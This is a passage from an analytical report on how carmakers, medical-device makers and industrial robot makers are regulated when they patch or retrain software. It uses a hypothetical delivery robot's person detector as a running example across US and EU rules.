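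Divided responsibility can also weaken an audit. Germany reported a case in which one authority had issued the management-system certificate and another the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority issue both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper replied that this would greatly affect carmakers that use several authorities, and suggested that authorities share information better for now. Germany's concern seems justified for urgent updates, because an authority that has never examined the company's process has to judge the result.

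The United States does not require approval in advance. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a car has a safety defect. A company can therefore send a security patch without waiting for approval, and the public gets a report if the defect leads to a recall. The disadvantage is that the company's update process may get no outside review until something has gone wrong. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, including monitoring and changes after deployment, and that comments are open until July 2027.

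Small robot makers are at a disadvantage under either system because their fleets log too few hours to reveal rare faults quickly. Suppose a new driving model has a dangerous fault that appears once per million hours of operation. In two million cars, each driven for an hour a day, it would appear about twice a day. The 1,000 delivery robots, working 20 hours a day, would produce one case every 50 days. A company with 50 such robots would wait almost three years on average for a case. Carmakers can also spread the cost of security staff, auditors and an update service over millions of vehicles.

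A manufacturer with a small fleet can partly make up for its size by counting near misses, which are more frequent than injuries. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of warning measures on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A robot maker could record how close people are when the robot starts to slow down, but would first have to show that this distance predicts collisions in corridors.

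### What robots would need to borrow the scheme

A robot maker would need an authority that can audit its update process and issue a certificate permitting the maker to release patches. Certification companies already audit development against IEC 62443-4-1, which includes patch management, so much of the method exists. But a certificate for a company's development process doesn't authorise the company to change a robot that another body has assessed. The two bodies would have to agree on which updates the audited process covers, or the robot maker could face the split that Germany complained about.

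The audit also needs a list of approved characteristics for each robot, so the manufacturer has something to compare an update with. For the delivery robot, the list could include the stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second, the 0.6 limit near people, the 200-millisecond limit for an order to slow down to take effect, and the share of people the detector may miss in a fixed test. An identification number that the building's owner can read would link the installed software to that list. Unlike the RXSWIN, it should come with a separate version number, so the owner can see whether a security fix is present.

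With these in place, the manufacturer could release the Bluetooth fix as soon as it finished its own tests, because none of the listed characteristics would change. The retrained detector would still need the authority's agreement. Carmakers don't yet have an agreed threshold for learned components, so robot makers have none to copy. A workable threshold would limit both the average miss rate and new errors on important groups of people. The authority would also have to keep some test images secret so that nobody could train the detector on them.

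Someone would also have to stay responsible for old robots. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts on the UN rules asked in 2026 what legal basis a regulation has for duties that continue after production ends, and which authority those duties concern. Small robot companies close or change owners more easily than carmakers, so a robot scheme would need a rule for who holds the signing keys and records if the manufacturer no longer exists.

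Shared components could reduce the burden on small firms. Britain's October 2026 paper on Regulation 185 considers approving a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the assessment for each car model that uses it. The paper also warns that the requirements may be hard to divide, that a supplier may withhold information and that legal responsibility may be unclear. For robots, a supplier could have a person detector approved once, collect records of near misses from several manufacturers and retrain the detector for all of them. Each manufacturer would still have to test the detector with its own robot's cameras, computer and braking distance.

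## Medical devices: authorising changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices may be sold, but it does not require a new review for every update. A change that only strengthens security normally needs no new application. FDA can also approve a plan for changes to learned software in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. If the delivery robot were a medical device, its Bluetooth fix would probably need no application, but retraining its person detector would need either an application or an approved plan.

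### When a security patch needs no application

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. A later change needs another 510(k) if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly changes the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) provides an annotated flowchart for applying this rule.

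Manufacturers first check whether they made the change "solely to strengthen cybersecurity" and whether it has any other impact on the software or the device. If it has none, they probably don't need a new 510(k). They still have to analyse and test the change and keep a record of their reasoning, which FDA's investigators can demand to see. FDA's examples include a patch that removes a vulnerability and a change that adds encryption to a configuration file, along with a passcode and a timeout for remote users.

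A manufacturer that finds a side effect has to work through the rest of the flowchart. It doesn't normally need a 510(k) if the change only restores the specification that FDA cleared. It probably does need one if the change creates a new risk of serious injury, alters a protection against such an injury, or could significantly affect how well the device performs.

Two examples about a surgical robot show when an adjustment requires a new 510(k). The robot has two position sensors for each moving part and stops if their readings differ by more than a threshold. In both examples, the manufacturer adjusts the thresholds to reduce false stops. If the tip of the instrument still stays within its original movement limit after a fault, the adjustment doesn't count as a change to a protection. If the manufacturer also widens that limit, it needs a new 510(k), even if it found the wider limit safe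 in its own analysis.

Once the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to apply even if every test succeeds. If the manufacturer decides not to apply and a test then gives an unexpected result, it has to reconsider. Manufacturers also have to compare each new version with the last one FDA cleared, because small effects add up. On the delivery robot, an order to slow down takes effect in 150 milliseconds, and the limit is 200. Six patches that each added 10 milliseconds would all look harmless compared with the version before, but together they would raise the delay to 210 milliseconds.

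Adding the missing length check to the Bluetooth software easily passes this test. The kernel fix passes only if the engineers can show that it doesn't disturb the detector's timing. Retraining the detector fails, even though its purpose is security, because it changes which people the robot detects. In FDA's closest example, changing the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care requires a new 510(k).

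### How soon FDA expects a patch

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the US law on medical devices. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets this definition broadly. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), treats a USB port as an ability to connect, even if only technicians use it.

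A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device has to submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities, and a list of the device's software components. The statute, as published by GovInfo, also requires the manufacturer to provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible out of cycle".

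The statute doesn't set a number of days for either schedule, so the manufacturer has to justify its own. FDA contrasts a networked thermometer with a surgical robot, which could do far more harm if attacked and may therefore need a shorter cycle. But an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other equipment in the hospital, so a manufacturer can't set the cycle from the device's hazards alone. FDA also recommends that the plan cover how fast updates can reach devices in use and that manufacturers assess a vulnerability separately for each version still in service.

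An application triggers these duties, so a device that FDA cleared before the law took effect comes under section 524B only when its manufacturer next has to apply, for example because of a major modification. Similarly, the repair duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply to older products only after a substantial modification.

FDA lists changes to encryption or authentication algorithms, new connections and changes to the update mechanism as ones that may affect cybersecurity and may require an application. But the 2017 guidance gives an example of added encryption that doesn't require one. The two can be consistent, because whether a change requires an application depends on its side effects. A manufacturer replacing a weakened signature method would therefore do well to consult FDA before the change becomes urgent.

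FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use does contain numbers. Manufacturers rate each vulnerability by how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt, then decide whether the risk is controlled. FDA typically doesn't review routine security patches before release. If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer normally has to report the problem, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce that duty if all of these conditions hold:

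- Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm because of the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer has warned customers, identified compensating measures and planned a repair.
- Within 60 days, it has fixed the vulnerability, validated the fix and distributed it.
- It shares information about vulnerabilities through an industry group.

The 60-day deadline is a condition for avoiding a report, but the manufacturer should still repair an uncontrolled risk as quickly as possible. Sixty days would be far too long for a robot that stayed connected, since more than half of the exploited flaws in Google's figures came under attack within a month of the patch. In one of FDA's examples, the manufacturer has no patch ready, so it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which makes the risk acceptable until the patch is ready.

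FDA adds that a compensating measure should not create more risk than the vulnerability does, as disconnecting a monitor that sends alarms to a nurses' station could.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2017 FDA approved new firmware for pacemakers originally made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. About 465,000 of the devices were in the United States. Without the update, a nearby attacker with commercially available equipment could have drained the battery or changed the pacing, though FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. A year earlier, the investment firm Muddy Waters had publicised security flaws in St. Jude's heart devices.

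The patch itself carried a risk. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. FDA's safety notice gave malfunction rates from the company's earlier firmware updates. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

| Malfunction | Published rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the device reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | About 750 |
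| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

If we count only complete failures, the update is worthwhile when more than about one patient in 33,000 would otherwise suffer an attack as harmful as such a failure. The true threshold is probably lower, because a patient whose pacemaker fails in a clinic has doctors nearby, unlike one whose pacemaker fails during an attack at home. But nobody knew how likely an attack was, and the malfunction rates came from older updates.

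The FDA and Abbott advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at the next regular visit. For patients who depended heavily on pacing, they suggested that doctors consider doing the update in a clinic with temporary pacing and a replacement device at hand. This was reasonable because an attacker could exploit the flaw only at close range, one patient at a time. It would have been too slow if attackers could have reached thousands of pacemakers over the internet.

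The same calculation favours a faster update for the delivery robot. At the pacemaker rates, one or two robots in a fleet of 1,000 would revert to their old software. There would be a 3% chance of at least one robot ceasing to work, and a technician could replace it. A powered exoskeleton is more like the pacemaker, because it could fail while someone is wearing it. The rates cover only failures during installation, not a defect that installs correctly on every robot and then makes the detector miss people.

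### How a predetermined change control plan works

The law that created section 524B also allowed FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. A plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. A patch that only strengthens security doesn't need one, so it doesn't belong in a plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

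FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes three parts for devices with AI.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that engineers can test. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update, whether all devices will get the same version, and whether a person or the software will make the change. FDA is willing to consider models that keep learning in use, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the automatic updates may change.

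Retraining on new data of the same kind is a typical candidate for advance authorisation. Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes FDA's example of a patient monitor whose maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided its sensitivity stays within set margins. Other candidates are supporting another make of scanner and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

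The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) lists its four topics as data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria before it has a new model to test. The test data have to be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites, so that a model can't pass by learning the peculiarities of one hospital.

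The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, if retraining might make a monitor less accurate for children, the assessment should identify that risk and the protocol should contain a test for it.

#### Changes outside the plan and missed criteria

Every change has to keep the device within its intended use. If a change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer follows the ordinary rules, including the 510(k) flowchart. Changing the plan generally requires another application, so a manufacturer can't relax a limit after a disappointing result.

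A manufacturer can't use the plan to release a new model that misses its acceptance criteria. It can abandon the change without penalty or apply for permission to release it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the exemption holds only if the company implements changes exactly as the plan prescribes. If a company releases a significant change that departs from the plan, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to have it seized or obtain a court order against the company.

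Most of the plans FDA has reviewed concern machine learning, but the law isn't limited to it. FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposes similar plans for devices in general. FDA also recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a new version must reach. Manufacturers may withhold trade secrets, so a hospital can learn that a limit exists but can't always judge how hard the test behind it was.

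### A sample plan for the person detector

The plan below is an illustration, and all its limits are invented. It assumes the delivery robot has the extra certified sensor described in the section on retesting, so the detector only has to stay below one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours.

*Description of modifications.* The manufacturer may retrain the detector on new images from office corridors to counter patterns, clothes or posters that hide people from it. The cameras, the network's structure, the robot's speeds and its intended use stay the same. Engineers start each retraining, and all robots get the same version.

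Under the modification protocol, the new version has to meet every limit in the table. The assessor keeps the test recordings secret, and they come from buildings that supplied no training images.

| Test | Limit for release |
|---|---|
| 10,000 encounters with people of all kinds | At most 4 people missed |
| People in those encounters whom the old version detected | At most 3 missed |
| 500 encounters with each of eight groups, such as wheelchair users and people on crutches | At most 1 missed in each group |
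| 500 encounters with each known attack pattern, old and new | At most 1 missed for each pattern |
| Time to process an image under full load | At most 76 of the 80 milliseconds available |
| Time spent driving slowly in empty corridors | At most 2% |
| 30,000 hours of silent running on real robots | No dangerous miss |

If the new version passes, the manufacturer installs it on ten robots for a day, then on 100, then on the rest. If it fails, the manufacturer may try once more, with new test recordings.

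*Impact assessment.* The benefit is that a printed pattern no longer hides people. The main risks are that the new version misses people the old one detected, works too slowly, or sees people who aren't there. The tests address each risk, and the robots can return to 0.6 metres per second if a problem appears after release.

The limits on missed people follow the same statistics as the rule for failure-free tests, but they allow a few misses because requiring none would often reject a good detector over one unlucky image. Passing shows with 95% confidence that a version misses fewer than one person in 1,000 overall and fewer than one in 100 within each group.

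The cap on attempts is just as important, because a detector exactly at one of these limits has up to a 5% chance of passing that test by luck. If the manufacturer could retrain and retest ten times, the chance of passing at least once would rise to as much as 40%.

Suppose the new version misses two of the 500 people on crutches but passes every other test. The manufacturer can't release it, even though it would protect everyone else from the printed pattern. The robots stay at 0.6 metres per second while the engineers add pictures of people on crutches and use their second attempt. If that also fails, the manufacturer has to ask the assessor for a decision.

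The plan normally removes the wait for that decision, but it doesn't shorten the tests or the time needed to collect and label new training images.

### Planned changes in European law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses most higher-risk devices. If it has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs the body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions for use.

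The term "significant change" has a narrower role. Many older devices may stay on the market for a transitional period under certificates from before the regulation, but they lose this right if the manufacturer significantly changes their design or intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work together, lists security updates among the software changes that normally aren't significant. A change to the algorithm may well be significant. This is close to the FDA's treatment of security patches, although it comes from guidance on older devices.

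The EU's AI Act contains the closest European counterpart to FDA's change plans. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. For a system that keeps learning in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, so planned retraining of a frozen model should also avoid a new assessment.

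The AI Act doesn't prescribe the FDA's three-part format, and it doesn't replace the device rules. A manufacturer that plans a retraining in line with the Act could still need the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation. It would make sense to submit one plan for both.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Machinery has a separate arrangement.

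### Which robots could use such a plan

The FDA wants manufacturers to specify changes in advance, but nobody can predict next year's attack. The sample plan therefore limits what the manufacturer may alter, whatever the attack looks like. It would cover an attack that uses a new pattern on a shirt, an umbrella or a parcel, provided more training images can solve the problem.

The plan would not cover some other attacks. If someone found that a cheap laser pointer blinds the cameras, the remedy might be an optical filter or an extra camera, which the plan excludes. The flyer that made VicOne's robot dog raise its fists is even harder to defend against. The robot's manufacturer could train the model to ignore written words, but a robot that needs to read door signs would then lose part of its function. Broadening the plan to "any retraining that improves security" would cover more attacks,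 but the assessor would no longer know what it had approved. A manufacturer therefore needs a slow mode or another compensating measure for every attack the plan doesn't cover.

Plans of this kind also depend on a task with a measurable result. A patient monitor or a person detector either detects what it should or misses it. A general-purpose household robot might load a dishwasher, carry hot soup and help someone out of a chair, and it could injure people in different ways during each task. To show that a retrained model causes a dangerous failure in fewer than one run in 1,000 on each of 50 tasks, the manufacturer would need 3,000 failure-free runs per task, or 150,000 in total. At five minutes per run, 20 robots working around the clock would need 26 days. The results would not cover any other task the owner might ask for.

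It is more practical to write plans for the parts of such a robot that have a measurable job, such as detecting people or limiting grip force. The model that chooses the robot's movements could then change more freely within limits that separate monitors enforce. This works for collisions and excessive force, but less well for tasks such as carrying soup, because a monitor would have to detect that the bowl is hot and that a child is sitting under the table.

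Someone also needs the power to approve a plan and to act when a manufacturer ignores it. FDA has both powers by law. For a delivery robot, a certification body could write the plan into its certificate and withdraw the certificate after a breach. TÜV SÜD's acceptance of firmware "V1.5 or higher" for a Siemens controller is a precedent for certifying future versions, but that firmware is conventional software. Researchers have started to propose robot plans modelled on FDA's, but a certifier that adopted one would be vouching for a detector it had never tested.

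## Industrial robots: when an update makes a new machine in law

Most industrial robots reach the European market without approval from any authority. The manufacturer carries out its own assessment, declares that the machine meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE marking. The declaration covers the machine as it was when it first went on sale or into use. If somebody later changes the machine enough, the law treats it as a new one, which needs a new assessment and may have a new legal manufacturer.

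On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to robot arms in car plants and to the delivery robot, which a factory might buy to carry parts between workstations. Machines that went on sale under the old directive can stay on the market.

### The definition of a substantial modification

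A change is a substantial modification only if all four of these statements are true:

1. Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

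The fourth condition narrows the definition, so a change that makes a machine more dangerous is not a substantial modification if the remedy needs no new device. That doesn't make the change legal, because a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine no longer meets the requirements must correct it immediately and tell the authorities if people are at risk.

The security patch that adds the missing length check to the delivery robot's Bluetooth software meets the first condition. The second is debatable, because a manufacturer can plan for security updates in general but cannot foresee a particular flaw. The patch does not meet the third condition, because it creates no hazard and increases no risk, so it does not make the robot a new machine in law. If the patch delayed the person detector, it would increase a risk, but the remedy would be a faster patch, so the fourth condition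 would not be met.

**A retrained detector.** If the manufacturer planned the retraining and described it in its technical documentation, the change fails the second condition and is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the new model performs in tests. A detector that misses more people on crutches increases an existing risk. If the manufacturer responded by adding a sensor and connecting it to the safety controller, the change would be a substantial modification. It would not be one if the manufacturer rejected the new model or kept the robots slow.

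If the factory raises the robot's top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, which the manufacturer never planned, the robot needs more distance to brake and the risk increases. If the existing scanner can see far enough, engineers may only have to lengthen its protective zone in the settings. That adds no device, so the change arguably falls outside the definition of a substantial modification. If they have to connect a second scanner to the safety controller, or add ballast so that a loaded robot doesn't tip over in corners, the change is a substantial modification. Lowering the limit to 0.6 metres per second as a compensating measure is not one, provided that it creates no new hazard.

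The definition depends on what somebody has to add to the machine, so it suits physical conversions better than software. Retraining the detector can invalidate every test of it without coming close to the legal threshold.

An official guide may narrow the uncertainty. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings. The guide's first four chapters, which national experts endorsed in November, don't cover the subject.

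### When a plant or an integrator makes the change

Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine. If the factory's own engineers fit the second scanner, the factory has to assess the robot, compile the technical documentation, declare conformity on its sole responsibility and keep the records for at least ten years. This would be difficult because the original manufacturer has the source code and the test results. If the robot is part of a linked production line, the factory can limit these duties to the robot, provided its risk assessment shows that the change affects nothing else. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

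A factory that only installs the manufacturer's Bluetooth patch doesn't become a manufacturer. Importers and distributors, however, take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the modification isn't substantial.

A robot arm usually leaves its maker without a tool or a defined task, and the law then treats it as partly completed machinery. An integrator, a company that builds robot cells, adds the gripper, the fence and the safety controller, and becomes the manufacturer of the complete cell. On a literal reading, the integrator is therefore the manufacturer who must have foreseen a patch from the arm's maker. Integrators can prepare by stating in the cell's documentation that the arm maker's security updates are planned changes, and under what conditions the plant may install them. Even an unplanned patch would make the cell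 a new machine in law only if it increased a risk and required new protective measures.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's test

The Cyber Resilience Act defines "substantial modification" differently, as a change that affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. According to one of the Act's recitals, a security update normally isn't substantial if it reduces cybersecurity risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged. The Machinery Regulation's definition doesn't mention security updates, so engineers have to check a patch against all four of its conditions.

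| Change to the delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length check in the Bluetooth software | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Detector retrained against the printed pattern | Substantial only if unplanned, riskier and in need of new protective devices | Normally not substantial, because the purpose stays the same |
| Higher speed with a second scanner | Substantial if the manufacturer hadn't planned it | Not substantial unless it affects security or the intended purpose |
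| New remote control over the internet | Depends on the risk and the protection it needs | Probably substantial, because it gives attackers a new way in |

The two laws also differ on who becomes the manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, a factory that substantially modifies a robot for its own use takes on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an outsider who modifies a product takes on those duties only if they then supply it to others.

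### Protecting safety functions against corruption

The old directive contained little about attackers. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazardous situation.

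The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of every change to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not. The record of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. An inspector could therefore find out that a delivery robot received a new detector in March, even if the manufacturer never treated the update as a modification.

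A planned European standard, EN 50742, is meant to help engineers put these requirements into practice. According to *Planned standard for protection against corruption* by IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, the draft requires that functional safety remain guaranteed during and after an update. Manufacturers either assign each safety function one of four security levels, based on how likely a successful attack is, or follow IEC 62443. The standard doesn't apply to machines installed before its publication.

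EN 50742 was still in its final vote in October 2026, the month the standards bodies had hoped to publish it. The delay matters most to makers of safety controllers and person-detecting scanners, who may assess their own products only if they fully apply standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. Products certified under the old directive get some relief. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), their certificates remain valid until they expire, and a notified body can issue a supplementary one that covers only the new cybersecurity or AI requirements.

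### Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving

A manufacturer can't assess a safety component without a notified body if the component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such a system built into a machine. The notified body must examine the design, inspect each machine or approve the manufacturer's whole quality system. For a built-in system, it assesses only that system, not the complete robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

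The delivery robot's detector learned from data before it went on sale and hasn't changed since. If it counts as self-evolving, an outside body has to assess it. Otherwise, the law probably requires no outside assessment, because a delivery robot isn't on the regulation's list of high-risk machines and the detector isn't a separate product.

The wording and the drafting history both support the second reading. "Self-evolving" suggests a system that alters its own behaviour, and the regulation's risk assessment rules refer to evolution during the machine's life. In 2021 the Commission proposed outside assessment for all AI systems that ensure safety functions, but the final text replaced this with the narrower "self-evolving" wording. Even if a manufacturer retrains the detector every three months, the manufacturer decides to make each change, so the detector isn't evolving by itself.

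The argument for including frozen models is based on the rule's purpose. A frozen network is also hard to inspect, so an independent check is useful whether or not the network keeps learning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) takes a broad view of the risk. It considers machines with AI as a safety function high-risk and assessment by a notified body crucial, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Industry associations complained in the same debate that nobody had settled what the phrase means.

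The experts writing the official guide haven't agreed either. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions, without saying who held which. By October the draft still lacked full approval, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide won't be legally binding. The narrow reading seems legally stronger, but a manufacturer whose safety case relies on a frozen detector would still be wise to have it assessed independently.

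The choice of procedure affects later updates. If a notified body has examined the detector's design, the manufacturer must report any change that may affect conformity and obtain an addition to the design certificate. Retraining would normally require this even though it isn't a substantial modification. Design certificates last at most five years. Approval of the whole quality system may be faster for a company that retrains often, because the notified body audits how the company develops and tests its models, much as authorities audit carmakers' update processes.

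### What moved from the AI Act into machinery law

Originally, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

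EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but says the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

The move also affects retraining. The AI Act's rule on predetermined changes lets a provider plan changes at the initial assessment, but the article containing it no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over. Manufacturers lose little if they can rely on the Machinery Regulation's own exclusion of planned changes. But that exclusion doesn't specify how precisely a manufacturer must describe a change in advance, so it is unclear whether "we may retrain the detector" would be enough. The Commission could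 settle this when it writes the new requirements.

The European Union also clarified which AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The person detector clearly qualifies. A route planner is meant for convenience but could still qualify if a wrong route might send the robot down a staircase.

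Whether a frozen detector counts as self-evolving may also affect its status under the AI Act, which generally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if product law requires a third-party assessment. If the detector doesn't need one, the Act's high-risk requirements may not apply to it, even if the safety case depends heavily on it.

### The request to postpone the cybersecurity rules

In January 2026, five industry associations asked the Commission to delay the rules on protecting machinery against corruption and on recording software versions until 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties begin. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), published by the association of agricultural machinery makers, argues that standards would arrive too late and that companies would have to go through two rounds of compliance within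 eleven months. An earlier version also asked to delay the AI rules by at least two years, but the associations dropped that request.

CEMA estimates the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common design behind a range of machines. The items add up to €1.33 million, including €1.2 million to pay six employees for two years of revisions. These are the associations' own estimates, and they don't show how much of the cost comes from complying early. Manufacturers would have to do much of this work for the Cyber Resilience Act anyway. The associations also estimate that duplicated work would cost certain manufacturers €5 million, but the breakdown in their letter doesn't show how they reached that total.

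ETUC opposed a delay in November 2025. It argued that the dangers of remote access were already known under the old directive, and that companies that had not prepared by then wouldn't use the extra time. A few EU countries and a consumer association also objected at a meeting that month, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* (2025). That document is by CECE, the construction equipment makers' association, which had signed the request for a delay.

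The European Commission replied at the April 2026 meeting that it foresaw no delay and was prioritising the standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B", and the Commission noted the suggestion. The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July, left the date at 20 January 2027.

The associations' best argument was that a standard was missing, and events have supported it. The guidance also came late. The Commission published the draft chapter on corruption on 19 October 2026, and national experts endorsed it on 5 November, eleven weeks before the rules apply. But a postponement would have allowed almost eleven months of sales without these protections, and an industrial robot sold in that period could stay in use for 20 years.

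### How plants patch robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the cell that an integrator builds around it. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements where security affects the robot's safety. In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 and planned a third part for companies that use robots. The American standard is voluntary, but the workplace safety agency OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard. Neither standard sets a deadline for installing patches.

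For that work, plants can turn to IEC 62443, which divides the tasks between supplier and plant. The supplier tests each security update and documents how to install it and the risk of not installing it. The supplier also has to tell customers whether its product is compatible with patches for other companies' software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, a plant shouldn't install the fix on a robot's operator panel until the robot's maker has confirmed that the two are compatible.

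IEC TR 62443-2-3, the part of the series on patch management, recommends that the plant keep a list of its equipment and software versions, find out which patches apply, test them, plan the installation and check afterwards that it succeeded. Each patch has a recorded status, such as approved by the supplier, authorised by the plant or installed, so the plant can see which robots are still waiting for a patch and why.

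#### Why plants wait for planned shutdowns

Robots on a production line depend on one another, so stopping one cell can soon stop the whole line. Suppose a line has 60 robots, and a technician needs half an hour per robot to install a patch, restart the robot and test its stop functions. Four technicians would need seven and a half hours to patch them all, during which the line makes nothing, and more time to restore the old software if the patch causes a fault. During a planned shutdown, the line is already empty and the specialists are on site.

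If the plant installs patches only during a shutdown every six months, a patch that arrives at a random time waits three months on average. By then, going by Google's figures, attackers would already be using most of the flaws they ever exploit. A fence around the robots, a separate safety controller and an isolated network can justify part of that delay, but only if the attacker can't get around them. The delivery robot works among people without a fence, and it can restart overnight when nobody needs it, so its manufacturer can't justify the same delay.

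#### Safety firmware and application software

Plants can install more patches between shutdowns if the safety software is separate from the rest. In many cells, the safety functions run on a controller with its own firmware, such as the one from Pilz, so a patch to the arm's operator panel leaves that firmware unchanged. Some robot makers similarly put a dedicated safety board in the arm's control cabinet to limit speed and reach.

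Rockwell Automation's documents describe a partial separation inside one controller. The customer's safety program has its own signature and lock, and engineers can edit the ordinary program without changing that signature, so a new recipe for the production line doesn't affect the tested safety program. But both programs run on the same firmware, so a security fix to the firmware also replaces the software that runs the safety functions. The customer then has to follow Rockwell's upgrade procedure for safety controllers, usually during a planned shutdown. A robot maker that wants its customers to patch quickly should therefore separate the firmware as well as the programs.

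### Voided conformity and hidden changes

Under the four conditions, an ordinary security patch is unlikely to void the declaration of conformity for a cell handed over years ago, because it neither increases a risk nor requires a new guard. Integrators understandably fear that every patch will, since the chapter of the guide that could reassure them doesn't exist yet, and an integrator that wrongly treats a change as minor may be held responsible for an accident. But if it forbids all updates, the cell keeps flaws that attackers already know about. A short list of permitted updates in the cell's documentation would protect both the integrator and the people who work there.

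Safety bodies, by contrast, fear that a general exemption for patches would let manufacturers hide real changes in them. For example, the manufacturer of the retrained detector could truthfully call the update a security fix even if it made the robot fail to detect a person in a wheelchair. An exemption based on an update's purpose would let that update through without a check.

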